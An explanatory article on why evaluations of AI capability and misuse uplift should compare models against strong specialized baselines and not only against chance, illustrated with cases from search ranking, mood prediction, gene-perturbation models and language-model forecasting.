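# Why AI capability and risk assessments need strong narrow baselines, not just chance baselines

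## What a baseline is and how the choice changes a result

In AI evaluation, a baseline is whatever an evaluator compares a system's result with. A test score of 70% looks impressive if random guessing scores 25%, but much less so if an ordinary phone app scores 68%. Developers and researchers often compare general models (models meant for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots) with guessing or with one another, but less often with the best existing specialized tool for the task.

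The choice of baseline affects claims about both capability and risk. Saying that a model can now do a task, or that it makes a crime easier, describes a change, and the size of that change depends on the baseline it is measured against.

### Guessing, rival models, people and specialized tools

This example uses an invented plant identification test with invented scores. Each question shows a photograph and four possible names, one of which is correct.

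| Who or what takes the test | Score | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 45 points |
| Beginner with a printed field guide | 40% | 30 points |
| General model B | 65% | 5 points |
| Plant identification app | 68% | 2 points |
| General model A | 70% | – |
| Professional botanist | 90% | –20 points |

A chance baseline, the lowest in the table, is the score of random guessing or of a trivial predictor, which ignores the case in front of it and always gives, say, the average or the most common answer. Model A's 45-point lead over chance shows only that it has learned something about plants. Even a chance baseline is easy to set wrongly. For example, on a test where nine in ten cases have the same answer, a rule that always gives that answer scores 90%.

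A peer comparison measures a general model only against other general models. It can help someone who has already decided to use one choose model A over model B, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. If both scores were 40 points lower, A would still lead B by five points, even though B would do no better than random guessing.

When a model is compared with people, the result depends on which people are chosen. Model A beats the beginner by 30 points and trails the botanist by 20, so the same data could be used to call it better or worse than human. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance on real benchmarks likewise depend on the mix of questions and the sample of humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a fixed reference group: a demographically representative sample of adults with at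 least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions, response format and tools. This group works well for questions about people in general but poorly for questions about botanists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, instead asks evaluators to disclose how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

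The app is a narrow baseline, meaning a simple or specialized method built for the task in question. A narrow baseline is strong if it is well tuned and among the best available. Comparing model A with the app shows a person who wants to identify plants whether the general model improves on what was already available. Here it improves very little, and the two-point lead may even be luck. If the test has 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is more than twice the lead over the app but only about a tenth of the 45-point lead over chance.

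Model A may still be a good model. The app cannot identify a bird or explain how to prune a rose, while a general model that only ties with the app on plants may also tie with specialists in many other fields. Model A's lead over chance is real whatever the app scores. But the app's score undermines the inference that machines could not identify plants before model A.

### Putting a number on the simple method

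Different tests use different units, so a two-point gap on one cannot stand beside a gap of 0.03 on another. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, needed a common scale in order to set simple methods against 36 published results from deep learning, the family of techniques that trains many-layered neural networks. They call their measure simple baseline strength:

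> simple baseline strength = (simple method − trivial predictor) ÷ (deep model − trivial predictor)

Each term is a score on the same test. With the app as the simple method and model A as the deep model, the result is (68 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 43/45, so the app achieves about 96% of model A's improvement over guessing. A value of 0 or below means that the simple method does no better than the trivial predictor, 1 means that it matches the deep model, and above 1 means that it outperforms the deep model. The formula also works when lower scores are better. If we count errors instead, the example becomes (32 − 75) ÷ (30 − 75), which is again 43/45 because the minus signs cancel.

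The measure assumes that the deep model beats the trivial predictor. If the margin is very small, so is the denominator, and a one-point change in either direction can change the ratio a lot. The choice of trivial predictor also matters. Suppose a plant tool scores 45%. Measured from random guessing, its strength is 20/45, or 44%. But if the third option is correct in 40% of the questions, a rule that always picks it scores 40%, and the tool's strength measured from that rule is only 5/30, or 17%.

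### From scores to uplift

Estimates of misuse bring a person into the picture. Uplift is how much more that person achieves with a model than with a stated set of other resources:

> uplift = success with the model − success without it, other resources held equal

If the beginner keeps the field guide throughout and copies out model A's answers, the score rises from 40% to 70%, an uplift of 30 points. But if the beginner has the app from the start and scores 68% by copying out its answers, switching to model A adds two points, even though the model, the test and the person are the same.

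The right figure depends on whether the beginner can use the app. A beginner who lacks the skills it demands can't get its 68%, so the gain is still 30 points, while one who can use it gains only two. An evaluator therefore has to state which tools exist and who can use them, and should not lower every estimate of uplift just because good specialized software exists.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to deliberate harm in their position paper, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) beyond what conventional tools, such as open documents, search engines and commodity software, already enable. They want experiments to have at least three conditions: people without AI, the AI on its own, and people with the AI. The people without AI,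 who form the control arm, should keep web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have, because taking those tools away would make any model look more dangerous than it is.

The AI-alone condition also shows whether the human adds anything to the model's performance. The beginner who copies out model A's answers scores 70%, exactly as model A does alone, so the human contributes nothing to the result. Had the beginner reached 80% by checking the model's answers against the guide, the pair would have scored higher than either could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call that synergy and distinguish it from uplift.

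Vaccaro and colleagues also measure uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with AI by performance without it. The beginner's ratio is 70/40, or 1.75, over the guide, and 70/68, or about 1.03, over the app. Ratios have no units, which helps in comparing studies that score their participants differently. When the person could do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that a model has created a new capability. But a ratio doesn't show how large the change is. A rise from 1% to 1.75% has the same ratio as a rise from 40% to 70%, and a rise from nothing to one success in a thousand counts as infinite. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar point about harm. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much more serious than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. A difference in percentage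 points, reported with the starting level, is harder to misread.

In practice, studies fall short of this definition. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the public experiments on harmful tasks and found samples that were too small, missing control conditions and scoring that differed from study to study. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of uplift in weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with what people can find through internet searches. In the plant example, internet search corresponds to the field guide and specialized software to the app. A trial that gives its control group only a search engine measures uplift for people who lack the specialized software or cannot run it. Those may be the right people to worry about, but the trial's designers have to justify that choice.

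### Marginal and absolute risk

A risk estimate depends on how much a person can do, how many people would try, and how much damage they would cause. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, which is the difference in risk relative to a baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that some kind of accident had a 1% chance each year before a model's release and a 1.2% chance afterwards. The absolute risk would then be 1.2%, and the model's marginal risk would be 0.2 percentage points.

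Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good evidence for their total probability, but a comparison can be informative even if both totals are uncertain. However, a marginal figure is meaningless without its baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a separate dispute over whether the baseline should include AI systems that are already available.

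A threat model states who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources, and this mostly determines which tools belong in the baseline. But in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations of models with downloadable weights still did not systematically compare those models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### An old complaint

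Researchers in other areas of computer science were accusing one another of choosing weak baselines well before anyone measured the uplift from chatbots. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) made this criticism of information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Armstrong and colleagues had already found the problem there in 2009. They surveyed ten years of papers on ranking documents and found no evidence that the technology had improved, even though paper after paper had reported an improvement over its baseline.

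Lin picked two recent papers that reported gains for neural networks, withheld their titles, and ran much older methods on the same test, a collection of news articles with about 250 search topics. The older system combined BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, with RM3, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. Lin tuned both by trying a grid of settings. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

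In the first paper, the best neural model scored 0.2971 and the strongest older method tested scored 0.2865. Lin's tuned version of the older method scored 0.2973, although the neural model kept a small lead on a second measure. In the second paper, the best neural model scored 0.272 and the best older baseline scored 0.250, while Lin's old system scored 0.2991. Lin attributed most of the difference to researchers tuning their own methods carefully and the baselines with little care, because a better baseline reduces the improvement they need to show to get published.

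Lin conceded that two papers prove only that the problem exists. Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues then measured how common it was in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). Of 109 papers that reported average precision on the same collection, 36 used a baseline below the median entry in the original 2004 competition. Only six beat that competition's best entry. Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to the tuned older system, to test whether gains over weak baselines would hold over a strong one. Four made no significant difference. The fifth raised the score from 0.3033 to 0.3152 in one of two test set-ups, and by a similar amount in the other.

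The neural approach did have some merit, and it soon improved. In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), an article for the December 2019 issue of the same journal, Lin publicly recanted, citing the progress made in the months in between. The recantation does not vindicate the earlier papers, whose reported gains still depended on untuned baselines. It does show how quickly a finding based on a strong baseline can go out of date, because the finding applies only to the models tested and the next generation needs a new test.

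A starker example comes from medicine, with a baseline that needed no tuning. Researchers had been building programs to monitor people's mental wellbeing from data collected by their phones. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) asked whether such programs beat the guess that each patient feels the way that patient usually feels, which they called the personal baseline. The weaker population baseline assumes that everyone is always in the group's most common or average state. Both are trivial predictors, but the personal baseline is stronger because people differ from one another far more than they vary from day to day. For some measures of mood, the personal baseline alone accounts for over 80% of the variance.

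DeMasi and colleagues used two public datasets that combine phone location records with daily self-reports. After they dropped people with too little data, 15 students remained in one dataset and 31 members of a university community in the other. From the location records they computed measures such as distance travelled, the share of the day spent at home and how routine the day was. They trained several standard machine learning methods to predict whether someone was stressed or happy on a given day, and kept whichever made the fewest errors. They subtracted the model's error from the personal baseline's error and called the difference user lift.

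| Yes-or-no prediction | Error of personal baseline | Error of best personal model | User lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, students | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | .481 |
| Happiness, community | 16.51% | 18.67% | –2.17 | .967 |
| Stress, community | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | .240 |

The p-values come from a test of whether the average lift was greater than zero, and none is close to the usual cutoff of .05. When DeMasi and colleagues had the models predict the level of stress or happiness instead of a yes or no, all three did slightly worse than the personal baseline. But the same models did far better than the population baseline, and they would have looked successful if the paper had reported only that comparison.

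With 15 and 31 people, the tests could easily have missed a small benefit, and the 1.82 points for stress may be such a benefit. The participants were also not patients. DeMasi and colleagues point out that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the personal baseline easier to beat. But when they searched the literature since 2010 for studies that predicted mood or stress from sensor data, they found that only about 23% reported the personal baseline, so most did not show whether their models beat it.

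## Predicting what happens when genes are switched on or off

Most cells in the body carry the same genes but use them to very different degrees. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so biologists measure the gene's activity, or expression, by counting its RNA molecules. They can also raise or lower a chosen gene's activity, using different variants of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and they call such a change a perturbation. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they perturb different genes in different cells and then count the RNA in each cell separately.

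The results help to show what each gene does and which genes might make good drug targets, but the experiments are expensive. Testing all possible pairs of genes would take about 500 million experiments, according to a commentary on preLights, a site where biologists discuss new research. A program that could predict the results would let laboratories run only the most promising experiments. Given the names of one or two genes, it would predict the average expression of every gene in cells where those genes have been switched on or off.

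Foundation models looked like a good way to build such a program. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, trace the idea to the success of large language models. Public databases hold measurements of over 100 million cells, and developers hoped that a model trained on as many of them as possible would learn general patterns of biology, much as a language model learns grammar and facts from text. Geneformer's developers wrote that their model had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics". Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), who work at Pfizer, explain in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* why these models appealed to drug companies. Perturbation datasets are small and costly, so a model that had already learned how genes work together might need only a little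 new data to adapt.

### Adding up two effects

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this hope in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, published in *Nature Methods*. They tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. Of the five foundation models, only scGPT and scFoundation were claimed to predict the effects of perturbations. For the other three, they added a linear step that converts the model's internal representation of a cell into expression values.

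Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first tested predictions for pairs of genes, using data from an earlier experiment on leukemia cells. That experiment had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the seven models on all 100 single-gene perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then had the models predict the effects of the other 62. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

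They compared the models with two baselines, neither of which uses any data on pairs. The "no change" baseline always predicts the expression seen in untreated cells. The additive baseline assumes that two perturbations together do what each does alone:

> expression after A and B = expression after A + expression after B − expression in untreated cells

The additive baseline subtracts the untreated level because both single measurements already include it. Suppose a gene's expression is 2.0 in untreated cells, 2.6 after perturbing A and 3.1 after perturbing B. The additive baseline predicts 2.6 + 3.1 − 2.0 = 3.7 after perturbing both. If the experiment gives 3.5, this baseline is off by 0.2, while the "no change" baseline, which predicts 2.0, is off by 1.5. The values are logarithms, so adding the two changes means multiplying the effects on the RNA counts.

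Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored each prediction by the square root of the summed squared errors across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven models had substantially higher errors than the additive baseline. Other scoring methods and choices of genes gave the same overall result.

But the additive baseline cannot find genetic interactions, where the joint effect of changing two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, because it assumes there are none. Biologists test pairs mainly to find these interactions, so a deep model that could spot them might still be more useful despite a higher average error. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction differed from the additive one by more than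 a threshold, and they tried every possible threshold.

No model did better at this than "no change". "No change" can compete because in the example it predicts 2.0 where the additive baseline predicts 3.7, and this gap counts as a predicted interaction. It flags every gene on which A and B have large effects, and is sometimes right because joint effects often fall short of the sum. It can never find the rarer cases in which the joint effect exceeds the sum. The deep models rarely predicted those cases either, and such predictions were even more rarely correct.

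The predictions suggest why. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same expression whichever genes the experimenters had perturbed. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but considerably less than the real measurements.

### Genes that nobody has perturbed yet

The additive formula needs a measurement of each gene on its own. Predicting the effect of a gene absent from the training data is harder, and the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had claimed that their models could do it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this claim using two new baselines and three datasets in which CRISPR had reduced the activity of genes.

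One was the mean, a trivial predictor: average the expression over all the perturbations in the training data, and predict that average whatever the new gene is. The other was a linear model:

> table of expression values ≈ G × W × Pᵀ + b

Here b is the mean baseline, and the rest of the formula corrects it. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, extracted from the training data by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. P does the same for each perturbed gene, and W is a small table of weights that links the two. Training finds the W that gives the smallest squared error. The model can handle a new perturbation because the perturbed gene is usually also a measured gene, so G already contains its ten numbers.

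None of the deep models tested consistently beat either baseline. The comparison excluded two of the seven models, CPA because its design does not allow it to predict unseen perturbations, and scFoundation because it needs genes that were mostly missing from these datasets.

The original papers had reported much better results, largely because of their choice of comparisons. These included GEARS, CPA and a linear model. CPA is easy to beat on a task it was not designed for, and it was particularly weak on pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the way the linear model was set up in the scGPT paper apparently made it predict no change for any perturbation it had not seen. A reader would have wrongly thought that scGPT had beaten a simple but sensible method.

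Some kinds of pretraining did help. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues extracted the numbers that scGPT and scFoundation use to represent each gene and put them into the linear model as G. This model beat the mean, but did not consistently beat the linear model built from the training data alone. Only a linear model whose P came from a separate perturbation experiment consistently came first. For two of the three datasets, that experiment used another type of cell. That linear model had a somewhat easier problem, because the separate experiment had already perturbed the gene in question. Perturbation data are also stronger evidence about what happens when someone changes a gene than data from unperturbed cells, which show which genes tend to be active together.

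Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the deep models mostly on default settings and capped their training at three days, so more careful tuning might have improved the results. But they also used fixed settings for the linear models, and they asked the developers of all the models to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports results from the original version. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not remove perturbations that might have failed in the laboratory.

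### What the pretraining contributed

Wong and colleagues at Pfizer independently reached a similar conclusion. They compared scGPT and GEARS with the mean on three datasets, using Pearson delta, which is the correlation between the predicted and real changes in expression relative to untreated cells. A score of 1 means that the predicted changes are exactly proportional to the real ones. The mean scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT.

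Wong and colleagues then improved the mean by creating a "CRISPR-informed mean". If CRISPR turns a gene down, that gene's own expression should fall, so the new baseline predicts zero for it. If CRISPR turns the gene up, it predicts twice the average. For every other gene, it still predicts the plain mean. On the 20 genes that change most in each experiment, the plain mean scored 0.04 below scGPT, while the CRISPR-informed mean scored 0.03 above it. This improvement reflects the measure as much as the method, since correcting the prediction for one gene out of 20, whose response was already known, was enough to change the winner.

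In their most informative experiment, they trained scGPT from random starting values, without first pretraining it on millions of cells. Its average score differed from that of the pretrained version by only 0.004. When they also removed the transformer, the component that scGPT shares with large language models, the score hardly changed and training ran about 20 times faster. These averages come from ten training runs on each of only three datasets, so they are weak evidence about other data. But if pretraining had taught scGPT something important about how genes affect each other, removing it should have made its predictions worse.

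Wong and colleagues see the CRISPR-informed mean as a minimum standard, and argue that a model that fails to reach it doesn't deserve much confidence. They do not recommend using the mean itself for drug discovery, because it contains no information about how one gene affects another, which is what these predictions are meant to reveal.

### The reply: blame the metrics

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) at Shift Bioscience, a cell rejuvenation company, argued that if predicting the same thing for every gene scores well, the scoring may be at fault.

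Part of their argument concerns changes that almost all perturbations share. Suppose that any perturbation stresses cells, and that this stress changes three genes by +2, +1 and −1 on average. One perturbation changes them by +2.2, +0.9 and −1.2. The mean baseline predicts the average changes, and its Pearson delta is above 0.99, even though it misses everything specific to that perturbation (+0.2, −0.1 and −0.2).

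Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, showed how common such shared shifts are. In one widely used dataset, 46% of the perturbed cells were in an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of the untreated ones. They attribute this to chromosome damage, which many perturbations cause and which stops these cells from dividing. Across ten datasets, models scored better when the shared shift was larger, with a correlation of 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. On this measure, the mean beat every deep model on all ten datasets.

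Their remedy is to measure changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated cell. In the example, a model then has to predict +0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, and the mean, which predicts zero for all three, gets no credit. With this change, every method's score fell sharply, and scGPT came out marginally ahead. On the coarser task of separating perturbations that destabilize chromosomes from those that don't, scGPT scored 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5, and no other method scored substantially above 0.5. So scGPT had learned something real, though not much, that the older measure hid.

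The shared shift cannot explain all of the earlier results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues relied mainly on the distance between predicted and observed expression, which doesn't involve untreated cells, and Viñas Torné and colleagues say that measures of this type may be more robust. If anything, a shared shift should put the additive baseline at a disadvantage on that measure, because adding two single effects counts the shared part twice.

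Mejia and colleagues object to distances for a separate reason. Most perturbations noticeably change only a few genes out of thousands, so a method that predicts the average for everything is nearly right on most genes, which hides its errors on the few that respond. They demonstrated the problem by splitting the cells from each perturbation in half and using one half to predict the other. No model could reasonably be expected to do better than this repeat of the same experiment. Yet on one of their two datasets, the repeat scored worse by ordinary squared error than both the mean and the untreated cells, because averages over fewer cells are noisier. Squared error can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to another 2025 benchmark, likewise shows mathematically that a model with no perturbation effect can have a lower squared error than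 the true model.

Mejia and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the genes that distinguish a perturbation from the others. On their new scale, a perfect prediction scores 1 and the mean scores zero or slightly less. They also retrained GEARS to minimize the weighted error. On pairs of genes, its median score rose from −0.068 to 0.555, close to the repeated experiment's score. On unseen genes the gain was smaller, and GEARS overtook the mean only among the 5% of perturbations with the most widespread effects.

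This is good evidence that the usual way of training had held GEARS back. It does not show that GEARS beats the additive baseline on pairs, because Mejia and colleagues compared it only with the mean, the untreated cells and the repeated experiment. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a follow-up by Miller and colleagues from the same company, covers 14 datasets and 13 measures. It tests whether each measure separates good predictions from uninformative ones, and finds that ordinary squared error and Pearson delta often fail. On the measures that pass, deep models beat the mean, the untreated cells and the linear baseline, and "in some cases" the additive baseline.

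Shift Bioscience has a stake in the answer. Henry Miller, its head of machine learning, told Scientist Live that such models help drive the company's search for drug targets. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, since the failure of the repeated experiment is easy to understand and other groups have found related problems. But according to the paper's title, the models beat "uninformative" baselines. The additive formula is informative because it uses real measurements of both genes, and the claim is much weaker when the models are compared with it.

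In their November 2025 talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze conceded some of this. They listed shared shifts as a weakness of Pearson delta, and noise as a weakness of scoring all genes together. They also pointed out problems with the alternatives. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be, and scoring only the genes that change most doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes that never happen.

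### Copied predictions and a random forest

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi et al., October 2026) described another flaw in the scoring. It compared eight methods on six datasets in which single genes were turned down. A common way to score a model is to check how many of the genes it predicts will change significantly actually do. The significance test compares perturbed cells with untreated ones. But many models produce only one average profile for each perturbation, so the evaluation software copies it until there are as many "cells" as in the real experiment.

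The copies add no information, but the test counts each one as a new observation. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times as large as with a single copy, so tiny predicted changes become "significant". Panagopoulos and colleagues found that 67.1% of all predicted effects passed the test. The test even marked as significant 69.2% of the predictions from the baseline that always predicts the average untreated cell, and therefore no change.

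The damage depends on how many genes an evaluator looks at. When Panagopoulos and colleagues went from the top 50 genes to the top 4,000, or as many as a dataset allowed, the winner on this measure changed in 86.7% of comparisons. On the other measures it changed in a third of them at most. They therefore based their own ranking on the top 50, 100 and 200 genes, where the flaw matters less. This table gives their averages, multiplied by 100:

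| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with Gene Ontology | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.19 |
| Random forest with scFoundation | 11.77 | 51.92 | 7.10 |
| Mean of training perturbations | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.65 |
| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.09 |
| Ridge regression with scFoundation | 12.32 | 45.96 | 6.37 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.33 |
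| Mean of untreated cells | 14.59 | 33.23 | 4.69 |
| Large perturbation model (LPM) | 25.14 | 26.70 | 4.42 |

A random forest, a standard tool that long predates these models, averages the predictions of many decision trees. The Gene Ontology catalogues what is known about each gene's function. GEARS also uses it, so the forest's lead over GEARS cannot come from extra biological information. The forest that used scFoundation's representation of genes came second overall and beat the mean on every measure, which suggests that the pretraining had captured something useful. The forest, though simpler, made better use of it than the more elaborate methods had.

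The linear model did worse than the mean, contrary to what the 2025 results suggested. Panagopoulos and colleagues suspect that the model looked better in the earlier paper because that paper focused on highly expressed genes, whether or not they respond to the perturbation. They did not test the version of the linear model that did best in that paper, which used information from a separate perturbation experiment.

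The comparison is also a limited test of deep learning, because it includes only two deep predictors, GEARS and LPM, both run on default settings. Both had higher squared error than a prediction of no change, so simple baseline strength can't be calculated sensibly. LPM's last place is surprising, because *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025), which introduced it, reports that it significantly outperformed the best existing methods in every setting tested. One possible reason is that LPM used no catalogue of gene functions and no pretraining here, so it had little information about genes that were entirely new to it.

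None of the methods is good in absolute terms. Of the genes that actually changed most, the best method put about 7% at the top of its list. This share is called the overlap.

### Asking a general language model

These models all specialize in cells, but some researchers have instead asked general language models to reason step by step about whether a perturbation will change a given gene. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the language models produce convincing explanations but poor predictions. On a dataset of drug treatments, the correct answer was "yes" 29% of the time, but 92.1% of one set-up's answers were "yes". A plausible biological link between a drug and a gene nearly always exists, and the models tended to treat it as proof of an effect.

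A simple baseline that counts how often each gene changed in the available experiments, ignoring which drug or perturbation the question is about, often did better than the language models. When Yuan and colleagues removed this shortcut by asking which perturbations affect one particular gene, the language models scored close to chance. A voting rule that used no language model, only the same gene's responses to similar perturbations, averaged 0.703 across four cell lines, where guessing scores 0.5. Giving language models the same evidence also improved their answers considerably. The models tested included small ones such as Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the largest models may do better.

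### The dispute in late 2026

Newer specialized models have had mixed results against simple methods. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports that its model leads on nearly all of 12 measures on two very large datasets and comes second on a smaller one in which CRISPR was used to turn genes down. It also reports that simple baselines which do well on one dataset often do very badly on another. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), the new deep model beats the other deep models, but in one comparison a linear model reaches a correlation of 0.515 and the new model reaches 0.460. The linear model's advantage probably comes from its gene descriptions, which a language model derived from text. *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) reports that a trivial linear baseline still beat every deep variant tested, although one of those was a simplified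 version.

The pattern extends to a related problem, where the treatment is familiar but the cell type is new. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage of scGen, a standard deep model, over a simple average of other cells' responses to capturing how strongly each cell type responds and in which direction. They estimated both with ordinary formulas, and the resulting method significantly outperformed scGen on eight of nine measures.

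Researchers now broadly accept that the older measures overrated the mean, and that some deep models do learn effects specific to a perturbation. They still disagree about which measure should replace the old ones, and the choice can change which method scores best. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) tested six other foundation models on several tasks, including this one, and found that none was consistently best and that the rankings depended on the measure.

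The case that deep models outperform the mean, a trivial predictor, is much stronger than the case that they outperform simple methods that use biological information, such as the additive formula or a random forest with gene annotations. The recalibrated measures have not yet settled whether deep models outperform these simple methods. Panagopoulos and colleagues plan to add scGPT, fine-tuned versions of the large models, and newer systems such as *TxPert*, which combines several networks of known biological relationships.

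## Language models that forecast time series and read tables

Geneformer and scGPT apply the idea behind language models to cells. Some forecasting researchers reused the language models themselves. They hoped that a model good at predicting the next word would also help to predict the next number, because a sentence and a record of hourly electricity use are both sequences. Other researchers gave language models tables to read. Both tasks already had specialized methods that needed little compute, so researchers can check what the language models add.

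### Forecasting from past values

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales. The simplest forecasts assume that tomorrow will be like today, or like the same day last week. Forecasters call the second rule "seasonal naive". According to *t₀* (2026), three other families of methods accounted for most forecasting practice before foundation models. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving less weight to older ones. ARIMA predicts each value from the values and forecast errors just before it. Gradient-boosted decision trees are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

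Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tried something even simpler than most of these, a one-layer linear forecaster:

> forecast = w₁ × oldest value + w₂ × next value + … + w_L × latest value

Each future step has its own set of weights, and training finds the weights that give the smallest error. Suppose a shop forecasts tomorrow's sales from the last seven days. The oldest value falls on the same weekday as tomorrow, so training might give it a weight of 0.7, today's value 0.3 and the rest 0. If those two values are 200 and 100, the forecast is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. A forecaster that looks back 336 hours to predict the next 96 needs 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights, a tiny number by the standards of deep learning.

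Zeng and colleagues had reason to suspect that earlier comparisons were unfair to simple methods. Several teams had reported that Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, were much better at long forecasts. But the baselines in those papers forecast one step at a time, treating each forecast as a real measurement when making the next, so their errors built up. Most of the Transformers predicted all the steps at once, as the linear forecaster does.

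The comparison covered five Transformers and nine datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and flu. The linear models won on all nine, usually with 20% to 50% less squared error than the best Transformer. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, the basic linear model had a squared error of 0.140 and the best Transformer 0.193. On one dataset of equipment temperatures, the linear models' lead at the same horizon was under 1%. On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat all five Transformers.

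*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) attributes the success of linear models to repeating cycles. A linear forecaster can copy yesterday's pattern with just a weight of 1 on the value from 24 hours earlier. It performs poorly when a series has no regular cycle, or when series in the same dataset have different cycles.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. It covered Transformers published between 2019 and 2022, and some of today's best forecasters are Transformers trained on far more data.

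### Taking the language model out

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examined three well-known systems built around language models. OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2, and Time-LLM uses LLaMA. In each system, an input stage converts the series into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors, and a final layer turns its output into a forecast.

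Tan and colleagues built three simpler versions of each system. In the first, they removed the language model and connected the input stage directly to the final layer. In the second, they replaced the language model with a single attention layer, and in the third, with a single transformer block. Both are small components that language models stack many times. They left the rest of the system unchanged, trained every version and compared the errors on 13 datasets using two measures, which gives 26 comparisons per system.

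| System | Best simpler version beats original | Plain removal beats original | Parameters, before → after removal | Training time on weather data, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 | 6,642 million → 0.2 million | 3,003 → 1.9 minutes |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 | 180 million → 8 million | 12 → 2.3 minutes |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 86 million → 4 million | 152 → 16 minutes |

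The first column of results favors the simpler versions because they get three chances to beat the original. The second column, counted from the paper's main results with ties left out, is fairer. Simply removing the language model won more often than it lost for all three systems, but only narrowly for OneFitsAll, and most of the differences were small. These three systems therefore gained nothing noticeable from a language model, though the results don't show that one makes forecasts worse. Training Time-LLM on the weather data took 50 hours, compared with two minutes for the version without LLaMA.

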